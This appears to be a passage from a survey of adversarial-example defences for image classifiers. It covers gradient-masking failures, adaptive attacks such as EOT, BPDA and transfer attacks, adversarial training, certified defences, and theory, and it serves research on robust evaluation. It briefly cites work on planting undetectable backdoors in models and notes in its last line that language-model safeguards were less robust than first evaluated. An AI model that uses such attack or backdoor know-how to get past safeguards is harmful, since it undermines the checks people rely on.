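They combined three such networks and attacked the ensemble with the version of AutoAttack for randomised models at 8/255. Without adversarial training, the defence kept 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best RobustBench entries at the time had 73.7% and 42.7%. Light adversarial training raised the defence's accuracy to 78.1% and 51.3%. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so the standard error of those results is about four percentage points.

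### Taking the attack apart stage by stage

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), including Carlini and Tramèr, tested the defence with existing methods. The networks with the highest scores weren't public, so the group trained its own with the released code. Under AutoAttack, these networks had 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, consistent with the results published with the code.

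They first plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice around an image and found a surface covered in tall spikes. When they fixed the random choices, the surface became much smoother but still had a large local minimum. Averaging over the randomness instead gave a steadier overall slope with small spikes. They concluded that plain gradient descent had little chance of working.

They also ran Zimmermann and colleagues' planted-example test, which the original attack passed only 60% of the time. The published scores were therefore unreliable, whether or not the defence was robust.

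The attack improved in stages. The table gives accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, computed without CrossMax and transferred | 32.6% |
| The same, averaged over the randomness (EOT) | 27.5% |
| Final corrected attack | 11.3% |

Plain PGD was more effective than AutoAttack, probably because its many steps partly averaged out the noise. The largest improvement came from computing the adversarial examples with a simple average in place of CrossMax, then using them against the complete defence. If CrossMax had made the network robust, these examples should have failed against it. The final accuracy is close to the 10% expected from guessing, though with 100 images its standard error is about three percentage points.

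### The bug in the attack

The first version of the attack appeared to do even better, leaving 3.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. After the averaging stage, Zhang and colleagues refined the images with more PGD steps on the complete defence, and repeated this for several rounds. Fort (2025) explains what went wrong in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*.

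In December 2024, Fort tried to reproduce the attack with code that tracked the size of every change, and got different results. The discrepancy came from how the attackers' code ran PGD over several rounds. Each round kept every pixel value within 8/255 of its value at the start of that round. But each new round started from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the permitted changes added up. The largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. The default of 20 rounds allowed changes of up to 160/255, more than enough to turn every picture the same grey.

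The attackers acknowledged the mistake within days and published a corrected version, with the figure of 11.3%, in February 2025. Their main conclusion still held, but they had overstated it in the first version.

A check separate from the attack would have caught the error. The evaluator saves the finished images and runs a short program that loads the originals, rejects any image whose largest difference from its original exceeds 8/255, and puts the rest through the defence again. This program shouldn't share code or variables with the attack, because a check that used the attack's own "starting image" would have repeated the mistake. Looking at a few images would also have helped, because one that Fort reproduced had changes of 83/255, which are plainly visible.

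Fort also ran a correctly bounded attack on a stronger version of the defence, which uses all 54 layers of the network, and reports a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. This is much more than 0.3% but less than half of the 48% originally reported, so both sides' results imply that AutoAttack greatly overestimated the defence's robustness.

### Why readable gradients misled people

The defence had seemed promising partly because people could interpret its gradients. Following an ordinary network's gradient from a blank image towards "cat", with no limit on the change, usually produces something that looks like noise, while following this defence's gradient produces something that looks like a cat. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned, and had found them earlier in adversarially trained networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model is robust if attacks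 on it typically produce changes that people can interpret.

Zhang and colleagues point out that this reverses the known relationship. Many robust models have readable gradients, but a model with readable gradients isn't necessarily robust, and this one had almost no robustness. The unlimited search showed that the gradient was useful over long distances, which made masking seem unlikely. But robustness at 8/255 depends on whether any change within that limit can alter the label, and a search that moves far from the image doesn't test that.

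Fort also argues that counting a change as the model's error is unfair if the change alters what people see. Two correctly bounded attacks made the model label a house "road" and the sea "mountain", and a lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly agreed with the new labels. This is a reasonable objection to the 8/255 budget on such small pictures, but two selected images can't show how often attacks change what people see.

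The search method can also make adversarial changes readable. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built changes as sums of patterns at several resolutions, and used this method to generate recognisable pictures from ordinary pretrained classifiers and CLIP models, which had no such defence.

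## Defences that have held up under attack

Purification and multi-resolution ensembles both proved less robust than adversarial training once evaluators fixed the attacks used to test them. Stronger attacks have lowered adversarial training's accuracy under attack by only a few points since 2018, and nearly all the best results on public rankings use it. Certified defences offer a firmer guarantee because their proofs also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, but they reduce accuracy more and usually cover smaller changes to the input.

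### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here E is the average over training images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. Jung and Szyller used these settings for CIFAR-10:

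1. Take a batch of 128 training images.
2. Run ten PGD steps of 2/255 on each image, from a random start within 8/255, and keep the altered version with the highest loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, and update the weights.
4. Go through the whole training set in this way 150 times.

Step 3 treats the altered images as fixed, although new weights may make a different alteration the worst one. This works because, for a small change in the weights, the maximum loss changes at the same rate as the loss on the current worst alteration, provided that PGD has found that alteration. If PGD stops at one with a lower loss, the update is calculated to reduce that loss rather than the maximum.

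Each update takes ten gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights, or about eleven times the work of ordinary training. The full run took Jung and Szyller about 82 minutes on one GH200 processor. They also trained the same type of network on images with random noise instead of an attack, and each pass through the data took about a sixth as long.

### A lower loss landscape

Adversarial training lowers the highest losses within the perturbation budget, since every update reduces the loss where PGD found it highest. Gradient masking leaves the high-loss points in place, but the gradients no longer lead to them. The gradients of an adversarially trained network remain usable. PGD reached nearly the same loss on such a network from 100,000 different starts, whereas on k-winners-take-all it wandered from plateau to plateau.

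Athalye and colleagues concluded that adversarial training doesn't obfuscate gradients, partly because their attacks succeeded on some images, but on no more than the defence's creators had reported. RobustBench, a public ranking, now provides better evidence. It lists eleven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that evaluators attacked with both AutoAttack and MultiTargeted. The second attack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.13 points. By contrast, simply repeating Square Attack lowered the k-winners-take-all entry's robust accuracy by 11 points.

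### From 47% to 74%

In 2018, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 0.031. RobustBench now lists it at 44.04% under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.0314). Better attacks have therefore lowered its accuracy by about three points, while they reduced the accuracy of several defences published alongside it to zero.

The best network on the same ranking has 73.71%. These entries show how the figure rose (in a name such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is a multiplier for the width):

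| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Additional real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
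| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two networks from 2020 come from the same paper and have the same design, so the extra images probably explain most of the 8.7 points between them. Network size matters less without extra data. In that paper, a WideResNet-34-20 trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 56.82% robust accuracy, almost as high as the far deeper network. With extra images, moving from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 raised accuracy from 62.76% to 65.87%. The quality of synthetic images seems to matter too, since 50 million from a newer generative model did better than 100 million from an older one.

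Better training methods, rather than more data or a larger network, account for about 14 of the 30 points gained since 2018. A 2022 entry with the same design as the 2018 network and no extra images reaches 58.04%.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 73.71% network as first on CIFAR-10. But Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the ranking may lag behind research. Habibi and colleagues reported 76.6% for their oscillator network, which would have been a record, but their own transfer attack reduced it to 70.6%.

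On ImageNet, the highest RobustBench accuracy in Bunzel's survey is 62.12% under AutoAttack at 4/255, from an adversarially trained network with an add-on called MeanSparse. That figure may be too high, because MeanSparse's scores on CIFAR-10 fell under a better attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported 71.0% under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, trained on about a billion images. Bunzel's RobustBench figures don't include that network, but its result suggests that more data and larger models still help.

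### What adversarial training gives up

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 models from RobustBench with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the RobustBench models were less accurate by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For about half of the models, nobody had published a figure for an ordinary network of the same design, so Bunzel used a similar one. With exact matches only, the average difference on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points.

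The top CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, close to the 94.78% of the ordinary network on RobustBench. This gap understates the loss in clean accuracy, because the ordinary network is smaller and was trained without synthetic images. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%. Two RobustBench entries recover some of the loss by combining an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. Both have about 95.2% clean accuracy, with robust accuracies of 69.71% and 68.06%.

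The protection also weakens quickly outside the training conditions. Durgule's clothing classifier, trained at a budget of 0.1, lost most of its accuracy when the budget doubled, and the ℓ∞-trained network that Nie and colleagues tested did far worse against ℓ2 changes. An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels, which an ℓ∞ attacker at 8/255 can't do, so the network's training didn't include such changes.

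The attack used in training has to be strong enough for the network. Single-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, and a milder form may appear as networks grow. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the transformer XCiT-L12 did worse under APGD than the smaller XCiT-M12 when both were trained on one-step examples. When XCiT-L12 was trained on two-step examples, it did better than XCiT-M12, with 47.60% robust accuracy on ImageNet.

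### Adding a masking defence to adversarial training

Adversarial training leaves many images unprotected, so researchers have often tried to improve it by adding another component. Several of these additions raised accuracy under the first attack used to test them, but under a stronger attack the model was less accurate than with adversarial training alone.

MeanSparse, a recent defence, modifies a trained network by replacing internal values that are close to their average with the average itself. This can remove part of an adversarial change, but it also blocks the gradient wherever a value is replaced. When evaluators used BPDA to get around the blocked gradients, both MeanSparse entries on the CIFAR-10 ranking fell below the networks they were built on. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.25% with BPDA,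 compared with 42.66% for the original network.

Another entry adds a neural ODE block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. Evaluators lowered its score by 7 points using adversarial examples computed on the original network without the block.

The table compares these results with three from earlier sections. All are for CIFAR-10 except the noise injection, which used 100 ImageNet categories.

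| Component added | Adversarial training alone | With the component, first attack | With the component, better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 47% | 80% | 30% |
| k-winners-take-all | 43.6% | 50.7% | 0.16% |
| Noise in the weights | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on the 71.07% network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on the 73.71% network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

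The last difference is too small to show that MeanSparse did harm, but it rules out the reported gain. The largest losses came with thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all, which had weakened the attack used in training. MeanSparse is applied after training, so it can't have this effect. It may still do damage by changing the internal values that the later layers had learned to use.

Added components may still improve adversarial training. The A3 module kept a three-point gain under AutoAttack, although nobody has reported an attack designed for it. A sensible way to test any such component is to compare the complete defence under an adaptive attack with the same adversarially trained network on its own.

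### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns a classifier into one with provable robustness by taking a vote over noisy copies of the image. The usual version dates from work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in 2019. Jung and Szyller applied it to CIFAR-10 like this:

1. Train a network on images with normally distributed noise added to every pixel value. The noise had a standard deviation σ of 0.25.
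2. To classify a new image, make 100 noisy copies, run them through the network and note the most common label.
3. Classify another 10,000 noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
4. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the label's true share of the vote, with 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is below one half, give no answer. Otherwise, return the label with a certified radius.

The certified radius is

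R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. No change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the winning label.

Suppose the classifier labels 9,000 of the 10,000 copies "cat". Allowing for sampling error, p is about 0.89. Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23, which gives a radius of 0.25 × 1.23, or about 0.31.

The proof depends on the noise and needs no assumption about the network. Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The two clouds overlap heavily if the shift is small compared with σ, so the vote can't change much, however irregular the network is. In the worst possible case, the share for "cat" falls to

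Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

A change of length 0.25 therefore leaves "cat" with at least Φ(1.23 − 1), or 59%, of the vote. This minimum falls to one half when the length equals R.

Jung and Szyller's smoothed ResNet-18 had 74.41% clean accuracy and classified 66.07% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.25. On ImageNet, with the same noise level and 1,000 votes per image, another ResNet-18 had 55.05% clean accuracy and 43.97% robust accuracy. ResNet-18 is a small standard network, and these results are not records.

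Training the CIFAR-10 network takes only about eight minutes, but each certified answer takes 10,100 runs of the network instead of one. The smoothed network is also less accurate on clean images. Bunzel lists 93.02% for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, almost 19 points more than for the smoothed one.

The certified changes are small. An ℓ2 radius of 0.25 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to about 1.15/255, while covering the usual 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74. With σ at 0.25, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies gives a radius of only 0.80, and ten times as many votes would raise it to 0.95. More noise allows larger radii, but reaching 1.74 with 10,000 votes would need a σ of at least 0.54, more than half the full range of a pixel value. With that much noise, the network would misclassify many more images.

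### Proofs for the ℓ∞ norm

Interval bound propagation handles ℓ∞ budgets directly, without voting. It replaces each pixel value with the range an attacker could reach, such as 112 to 128, and calculates the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could then produce. The image has a certificate if the true class's logit stays above every other logit throughout these ranges.

The calculated ranges are often too wide, because the method treats values that depend on each other as if they were independent. If x lies between 0 and 1, the method calculates a range from −1 to 1 for x − x, although the answer is always 0. CROWN-IBP narrows the ranges by adding linear bounds, and trains the network to keep them narrow.

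Jung and Szyller's CROWN-IBP network had 35.94% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 25.82% robust accuracy at 8/255. An older verifiable network on RobustBench does better, with 44.73% clean accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its proofs cover 32.24% of the images, so its true robust accuracy must lie between 32.24% and 32.64%. Robust accuracy is known much less precisely for adversarially trained networks without certificates, but the best of them classify more than twice as many images correctly under every attack tried so far.

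### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to one image, one norm and one radius. It holds against every attack within those limits, including attacks that don't use gradients. It doesn't cover a slightly larger change, or a change like a small rotation, which viewers hardly notice but which is large under the norm. With smoothing, the guarantee covers the vote over noisy copies of the image, and the underlying network may still change its answer on a single copy.

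A certified label can be wrong. The proof guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same, so a ship that it calls a truck can have a certificate for "truck". Researchers therefore count only images that the classifier labels correctly and that are also certified.

Smoothing certificates also carry a small risk of error. At 99.9% confidence, sampling error could invalidate up to about one in a thousand. Jung and Szyller also cite earlier work in which rounding errors in computer arithmetic let an attacker violate a mathematically correct certificate.

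### The canary audit

Robust accuracy is an average, so a network that scores 50% may misclassify some images after a change of 1/255. Jung and Szyller proposed looking for such weak points with canaries, which are training images that the auditor deliberately mislabels.

They first trained a reference network and used it to find images that seemed easy to push over a decision boundary. If m is the true class's logit minus the runner-up's, their score was

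m(x) − ε · Σ|∂m/∂xᵢ|

The sum is the largest drop in the margin under a linear approximation, as in the derivation of FGSM. They took the 500 CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest scores, 1% of the set, and relabelled each of these canaries as its runner-up class. They then trained a new network with the defence under test. For each canary whose wrong label the network had learned, they ran 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 to try to recover the true label.

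They tested standard adversarial training and two variants: MART, which puts more weight on misclassified images, and TRADES, which balances clean accuracy against robustness.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Attack success on ordinary test images | Canaries returned to their true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.31% | 36.82% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 88.59% |
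| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 64.29% |

With standard adversarial training, a change of 4/255 was already enough for 61% of the canaries. The three methods have similar robust accuracies, but their canaries behaved quite differently. Two more training runs with standard adversarial training gave similar results, at 88% to 89%.

Jung and Szyller interpret the high rates as failures that ordinary tests miss. This seems too strong, because the two attack columns measure different things. The attack on test images causes errors on images the network had classified correctly, whereas the attack on canaries changes the network's answer from a false label to the correct one. If that change is easy to cause, the network may have learned what the picture shows.

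Their control experiment supports this doubt. They matched each canary with an unaltered training image of the same class and a similar score. The network already mistook 23.8% of these images for the runner-up class, and PGD restored the true label for 99.16% of those, with a smaller average change than the canaries needed (2.82/255 against 3.87/255). Jung and Szyller accept that the canaries didn't create this weakness, and say that relabelling makes it easier to observe. In another experiment, they made the network memorise the false labels more firmly by showing it each canary ten times instead of once, which cut the share returned to their true label from 65.6% to 35.9%.

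The results for certified defences are easier to interpret. With smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. With CROWN-IBP, it was 0.0459 for ordinary images and 0.0090 for canaries, and about 4.6% of the canaries had a radius of zero. A defence can therefore have a positive average radius but guarantee almost nothing for some images. Jung and Szyller also attacked the canaries inside their certified radii, and none of the attacks succeeded. A single success would have revealed an error in the proof or the code.

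## Why defences keep getting broken

Apart from adversarial training and certified defences, most defences have lost much of their claimed robustness, often to slightly modified versions of existing attacks, as Marro and Lombardi (2023) point out in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. This is partly because attacking is easier than defending, and partly because researchers tend to test their own defences with attacks that are too weak. Both reasons matter only because the defences did not remove the adversarial examples.

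### One attack against all attacks

One strong attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but a researcher defending the claim has to rule out every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. The attacker also moves second, because the defence's design is already fixed when the paper appears, and anyone can then study the code and write an attack to suit it.

Marro and Lombardi put this asymmetry in terms of complexity theory. For an image x and a network with weights θ, the attacker and the defender try to solve different problems:

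- The attacker looks for one allowed change δ such that c(x + δ) ≠ c(x).
- The defender looks for weights θ such that c(x + δ) = c(x) for every allowed δ.

For networks built from ReLU units, the attacker's problem of finding a change to the input that fools the network is NP-complete. A proposed change is easy to check by running the network, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case. The defender's problem of finding weights that resist every attack is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even for a single image. Most complexity theorists believe this class is harder than NP, because checking a proposed set of weights means showing that no attack exists.

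These are worst-case results. The proofs use networks that encode logic puzzles, and finding adversarial examples for ordinary networks is much easier. Marro and Lombardi ran seven standard attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. For each image, they compared the closest adversarial example that any attack found with the exact distance to the nearest one. Together, the attacks overestimated that distance by only 2% to 5% on average.

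The asymmetry also applies to adversarial training, which has lost little accuracy to better attacks. So the asymmetry is a good reason to distrust any unproven claim of robustness, but it doesn't explain why better attacks reduce some defences' accuracy to zero and barely lower that of others.

### Researchers testing their own defences

Researchers who break their own defence usually have little to publish, so most published defences are ones their creators failed to break. As an invented example, suppose researchers try 100 ideas, of which five work, and their tests catch 80% of the 95 that don't. The remaining 19 are published along with the five that work, so 79% of the published defences are breakable. This can happen even if everyone is honest and the tests are fairly good.

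Creators of defences also tend to stop testing too soon, because a failed attack is the result they hoped for. An outside evaluator would look for the reason it failed. Several papers, including those on defensive distillation, thermometer encoding and error-correcting codes, contained evidence against their own claims.

Known techniques were enough to break all thirteen defences in the 2020 study, so the defences' creators had the means to find the attacks themselves. Most of their papers had already included an adaptive attack. Requiring one isn't enough, because researchers can meet the requirement with a weak attack. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still regard robustness to small perturbations as largely unsolved, and complain that poor evaluations have often held up progress.

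Attackers have the opposite incentive, and they make mistakes too. The first attacks on stochastic activation pruning and *Ensemble everything everywhere* both contained errors that made the defence look weaker than it was, although the main conclusions still held.

### Predictive patterns that people don't see

Better tests would have exposed these defences earlier but wouldn't have made them work. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks have the underlying weakness because they learn to use faint patterns in ordinary photographs that really do predict the label.

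They call any number that a network might compute from an image a feature, f(x). With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change for each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary images, but small adversarial changes can make it misleading. For example, suppose cat pictures contained a faint stripe pattern with a strength of 2/255, and dog pictures contained its reverse. A network could use the stripes to classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 could replace one pattern with the other. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

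Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by relabelling images:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a target class t for each training image, and alter the image slightly so that the network labels it t.
3. Give the altered image the label t, although it still looks like its original class.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on normal images with their correct labels.

They chose t either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to another. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on normal test images:

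| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random t | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, t set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If the rule relabels every cat as "dog", a network that learned from visible shapes would call cats dogs and score close to zero. The new network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned something about real dogs from the tiny changes the attack had made to other pictures.

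Adversarial examples transfer partly because separately trained networks are likely to learn the same faint patterns. A defence that only masks the gradient leaves the network relying on those patterns. An attacker can find them through another network, or through the same network with the defence removed, and use them against the defended network.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples may have other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, separated examples that change predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks of one trained network. To tell them apart, they checked whether each example also affected four networks of the same design trained from different random weights. Many examples were bugs when the perturbation budget was small, but PGD mostly changed features when it was larger.

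After a flip, crop or slight rotation, ordinary PGD examples at 16/255 kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, but examples that Crawford and colleagues had designed not to transfer went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

A defence might therefore remove the bugs and leave the features. Adversarial training seems to help with both. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD needed a budget of about 32/255 before it mainly changed features. Removing the features from the training data has worked less well. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and reported that ordinary training on it gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network kept only 2.0% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

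### One gradient step on a random network

Learned features can't be the only cause, because networks have adversarial examples before they learn anything. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved this for two-layer networks in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Their network has d inputs and k hidden units, and the sign of its output gives the class:

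f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ · x)

Here ψ is the activation function, each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random, and the entries of each wⱼ come from a normal distribution with variance 1/d. The input x has an ℓ2 length of √d. The argument rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output is of roughly constant size, however large d is.
- The gradient is also of roughly constant length.
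- The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d.

The network therefore behaves almost like a linear function around x, and one step of constant length along the gradient is enough to change the output's sign. This step becomes shorter relative to the input as d grows. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so the step would be roughly a fiftieth of the image's length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the activation function. This resembles the earlier linear example, in which many tiny changes added up to a large one.

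The theorem requires the number of hidden units to grow more slowly than exponentially with d. For ReLU units, the network must also have somewhat more hidden units than inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the limits on width and extended the result to deeper networks and a wide range of activation functions. Its proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient.

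Both results concern networks with random weights, as before training. Montanari and Wu cite a similar result for trained two-layer networks, but it allows at most √d training examples, or about 55 for images of CIFAR-10's size. Training can also remove this weakness, since adversarially trained networks resist single-step attacks on many images. The theorems suggest that such networks are normally fragile, and that a defence has to change the function the network computes to remove that fragility.

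### Could a defence hide adversarial examples permanently?

An attacker could find an encryption key by trying every possibility, but encryption relies on the fact that this would take far too long. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) applied the same principle to classifiers in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*.

They start with any task whose classifier has adversarial examples, and add a digital signature to each input. A signature is a short code that only the holder of a private key can produce, but anyone can check with the matching public key. The new classifier checks the signature first, rejects the input if the signature is invalid, and otherwise passes the input to the old classifier.

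An attacker can still find a small change that fools the old classifier, but the changed input needs a new signature. A valid signature exists and is short enough to fit within the budget, which here limits how many entries of the input may change. However, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find it. In the full construction, every input also carries its own public key, written in an error-correcting code so that the attacker can't replace the key without exceeding the budget.

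So adversarial examples can exist and still be infeasible to find, at least for a specially constructed task. But photographs don't come with signatures, and if cameras added them, the classifier would have to reject any photograph that was later edited, even if it was only resized. Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar could work for practical tasks such as image classification.

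They also proved a kind of converse, that if efficient attackers do worse than unlimited ones, the task must contain a search problem that is hard in typical cases and not just in the worst case. Nothing about masking defences suggests that they contain such a problem. A cryptographic defence has to obstruct every efficient search. Rounding and random noise obstruct plain gradient descent, but an attacker can get past them by replacing the rounding with a smooth function, averaging over the noise, or searching without gradients.

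Later results show that computational limits can help either the defender or the attacker. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (2022) constructs a task on which a very small model can resist efficient attackers, but resisting attackers with unlimited computation takes a much larger model. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) instead constructs a task for which a highly robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a classifier can be indistinguishable from a robust one even though every input has an adversarial example.

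Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved a more general result in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* Suppose one side has computing resources S and the other has less than about √S. For every classification task that a computer can learn efficiently enough, the stronger side has a single attack that fools every weaker defender, a defence that withstands every weaker attacker, or both. The theorem doesn't establish which is true of photographs, and its attacks have no perturbation budget.

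A defence can also check each input when it arrives. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack searches around the input and rejects it if any point within ε gets a different label. An exact search stops every attack within the budget, because the original image is within ε of the adversarial one and has a different label. But exact search is NP-hard, and a quick search may miss the original. On an ordinary network, the defence would also reject nearly every normal image, since nearly all of them have an adversarial example within ε.

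### Raising the attacker's costs

Defenders can reply that security rarely depends on making attacks impossible. A defence is useful if it makes an attack take more effort than it is worth, and few attackers have access to a company's model weights. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), a group from universities and technology companies, make this case in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

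Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then studied a commercial detector of phishing websites, which in July 2022 gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found simple tricks that attackers have used for decades.

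Deployed systems also contain more than one model. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, some of which didn't use machine learning, and a spammer had to get past all of them. The system's response was delayed, so an attacker couldn't easily learn from each attempt. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't normally query. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, agree that the threats researchers study don't always match how people use AI.

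Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence can be valuable even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. This argument is fair for some defences, such as query limits. They acknowledge that they can't prove that real attackers never compute gradients. An attacker who used gradients successfully might leave no obvious trace.

The argument is much weaker for gradient masking. An attacker without the weights can't compute the model's gradient anyway, so masking it doesn't hinder them. They can use transfer or score-based attacks, which often work well on masked models. The attack that broke k-winners-take-all almost completely took a lot of computation, but Square Attack, which takes much less and uses no gradients, causes most of the same drop in accuracy.

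Researchers have to design an attack only once, because others can reuse the code. AI agents can now do some of the design work.

Anyone who defends a method on the basis of the resources involved should therefore measure them, including people's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only three of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

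### The same mistake in privacy research

Research on model inversion attacks has recently followed the same pattern. In these attacks, someone with a classifier's weights tries to reconstruct its training data, such as the faces of the people it recognises. The attacker searches an image generator's outputs for a face that the classifier confidently assigns to the chosen person. Some defences alter the gradients that guide this search.

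Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) retested nine such defences in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. Earlier papers had often used one standard attack with fixed settings. Smith and colleagues made that attack's initial steps ten times larger and tried two other losses. One was a version of cross-entropy with the desired confidence set slightly above 100%, so its gradient for the target's logit levels off at about 0.05 instead of vanishing when the classifier is certain.

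The table shows how often a separate classifier recognised the right person in the reconstructed face, for three of the defences and an undefended network:

| Defence | FaceScrub, standard attack | FaceScrub, strongest attack | CelebA, standard attack | CelebA, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| Trap-MID (trapdoors) | 40.1% | 87.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
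| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 28.1% | 51.3% |

On FaceScrub, most of NegLS's apparent protection came from the weakness of the standard attack. All three defences still leak less than the undefended network, and the results for NegLS hardly changed on CelebA, so the defences may offer some real protection. But these results come from simple changes to one attack, and a better attack could recover more.

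The separate classifier can also give misleading results. An ordinary classifier recognised 43.0% of the faces reconstructed from one adversarially trained network, while an adversarially trained classifier recognised 90.1% of them. Across the defences, networks more robust to adversarial examples tended to leak more. Smith and colleagues suggest that this is because robust networks rely on visible features, which also make a reconstructed face recognisable.

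Language models have had similar problems. Rando and colleagues note that some of the models' safeguards were less robust than the original evaluations indicated.
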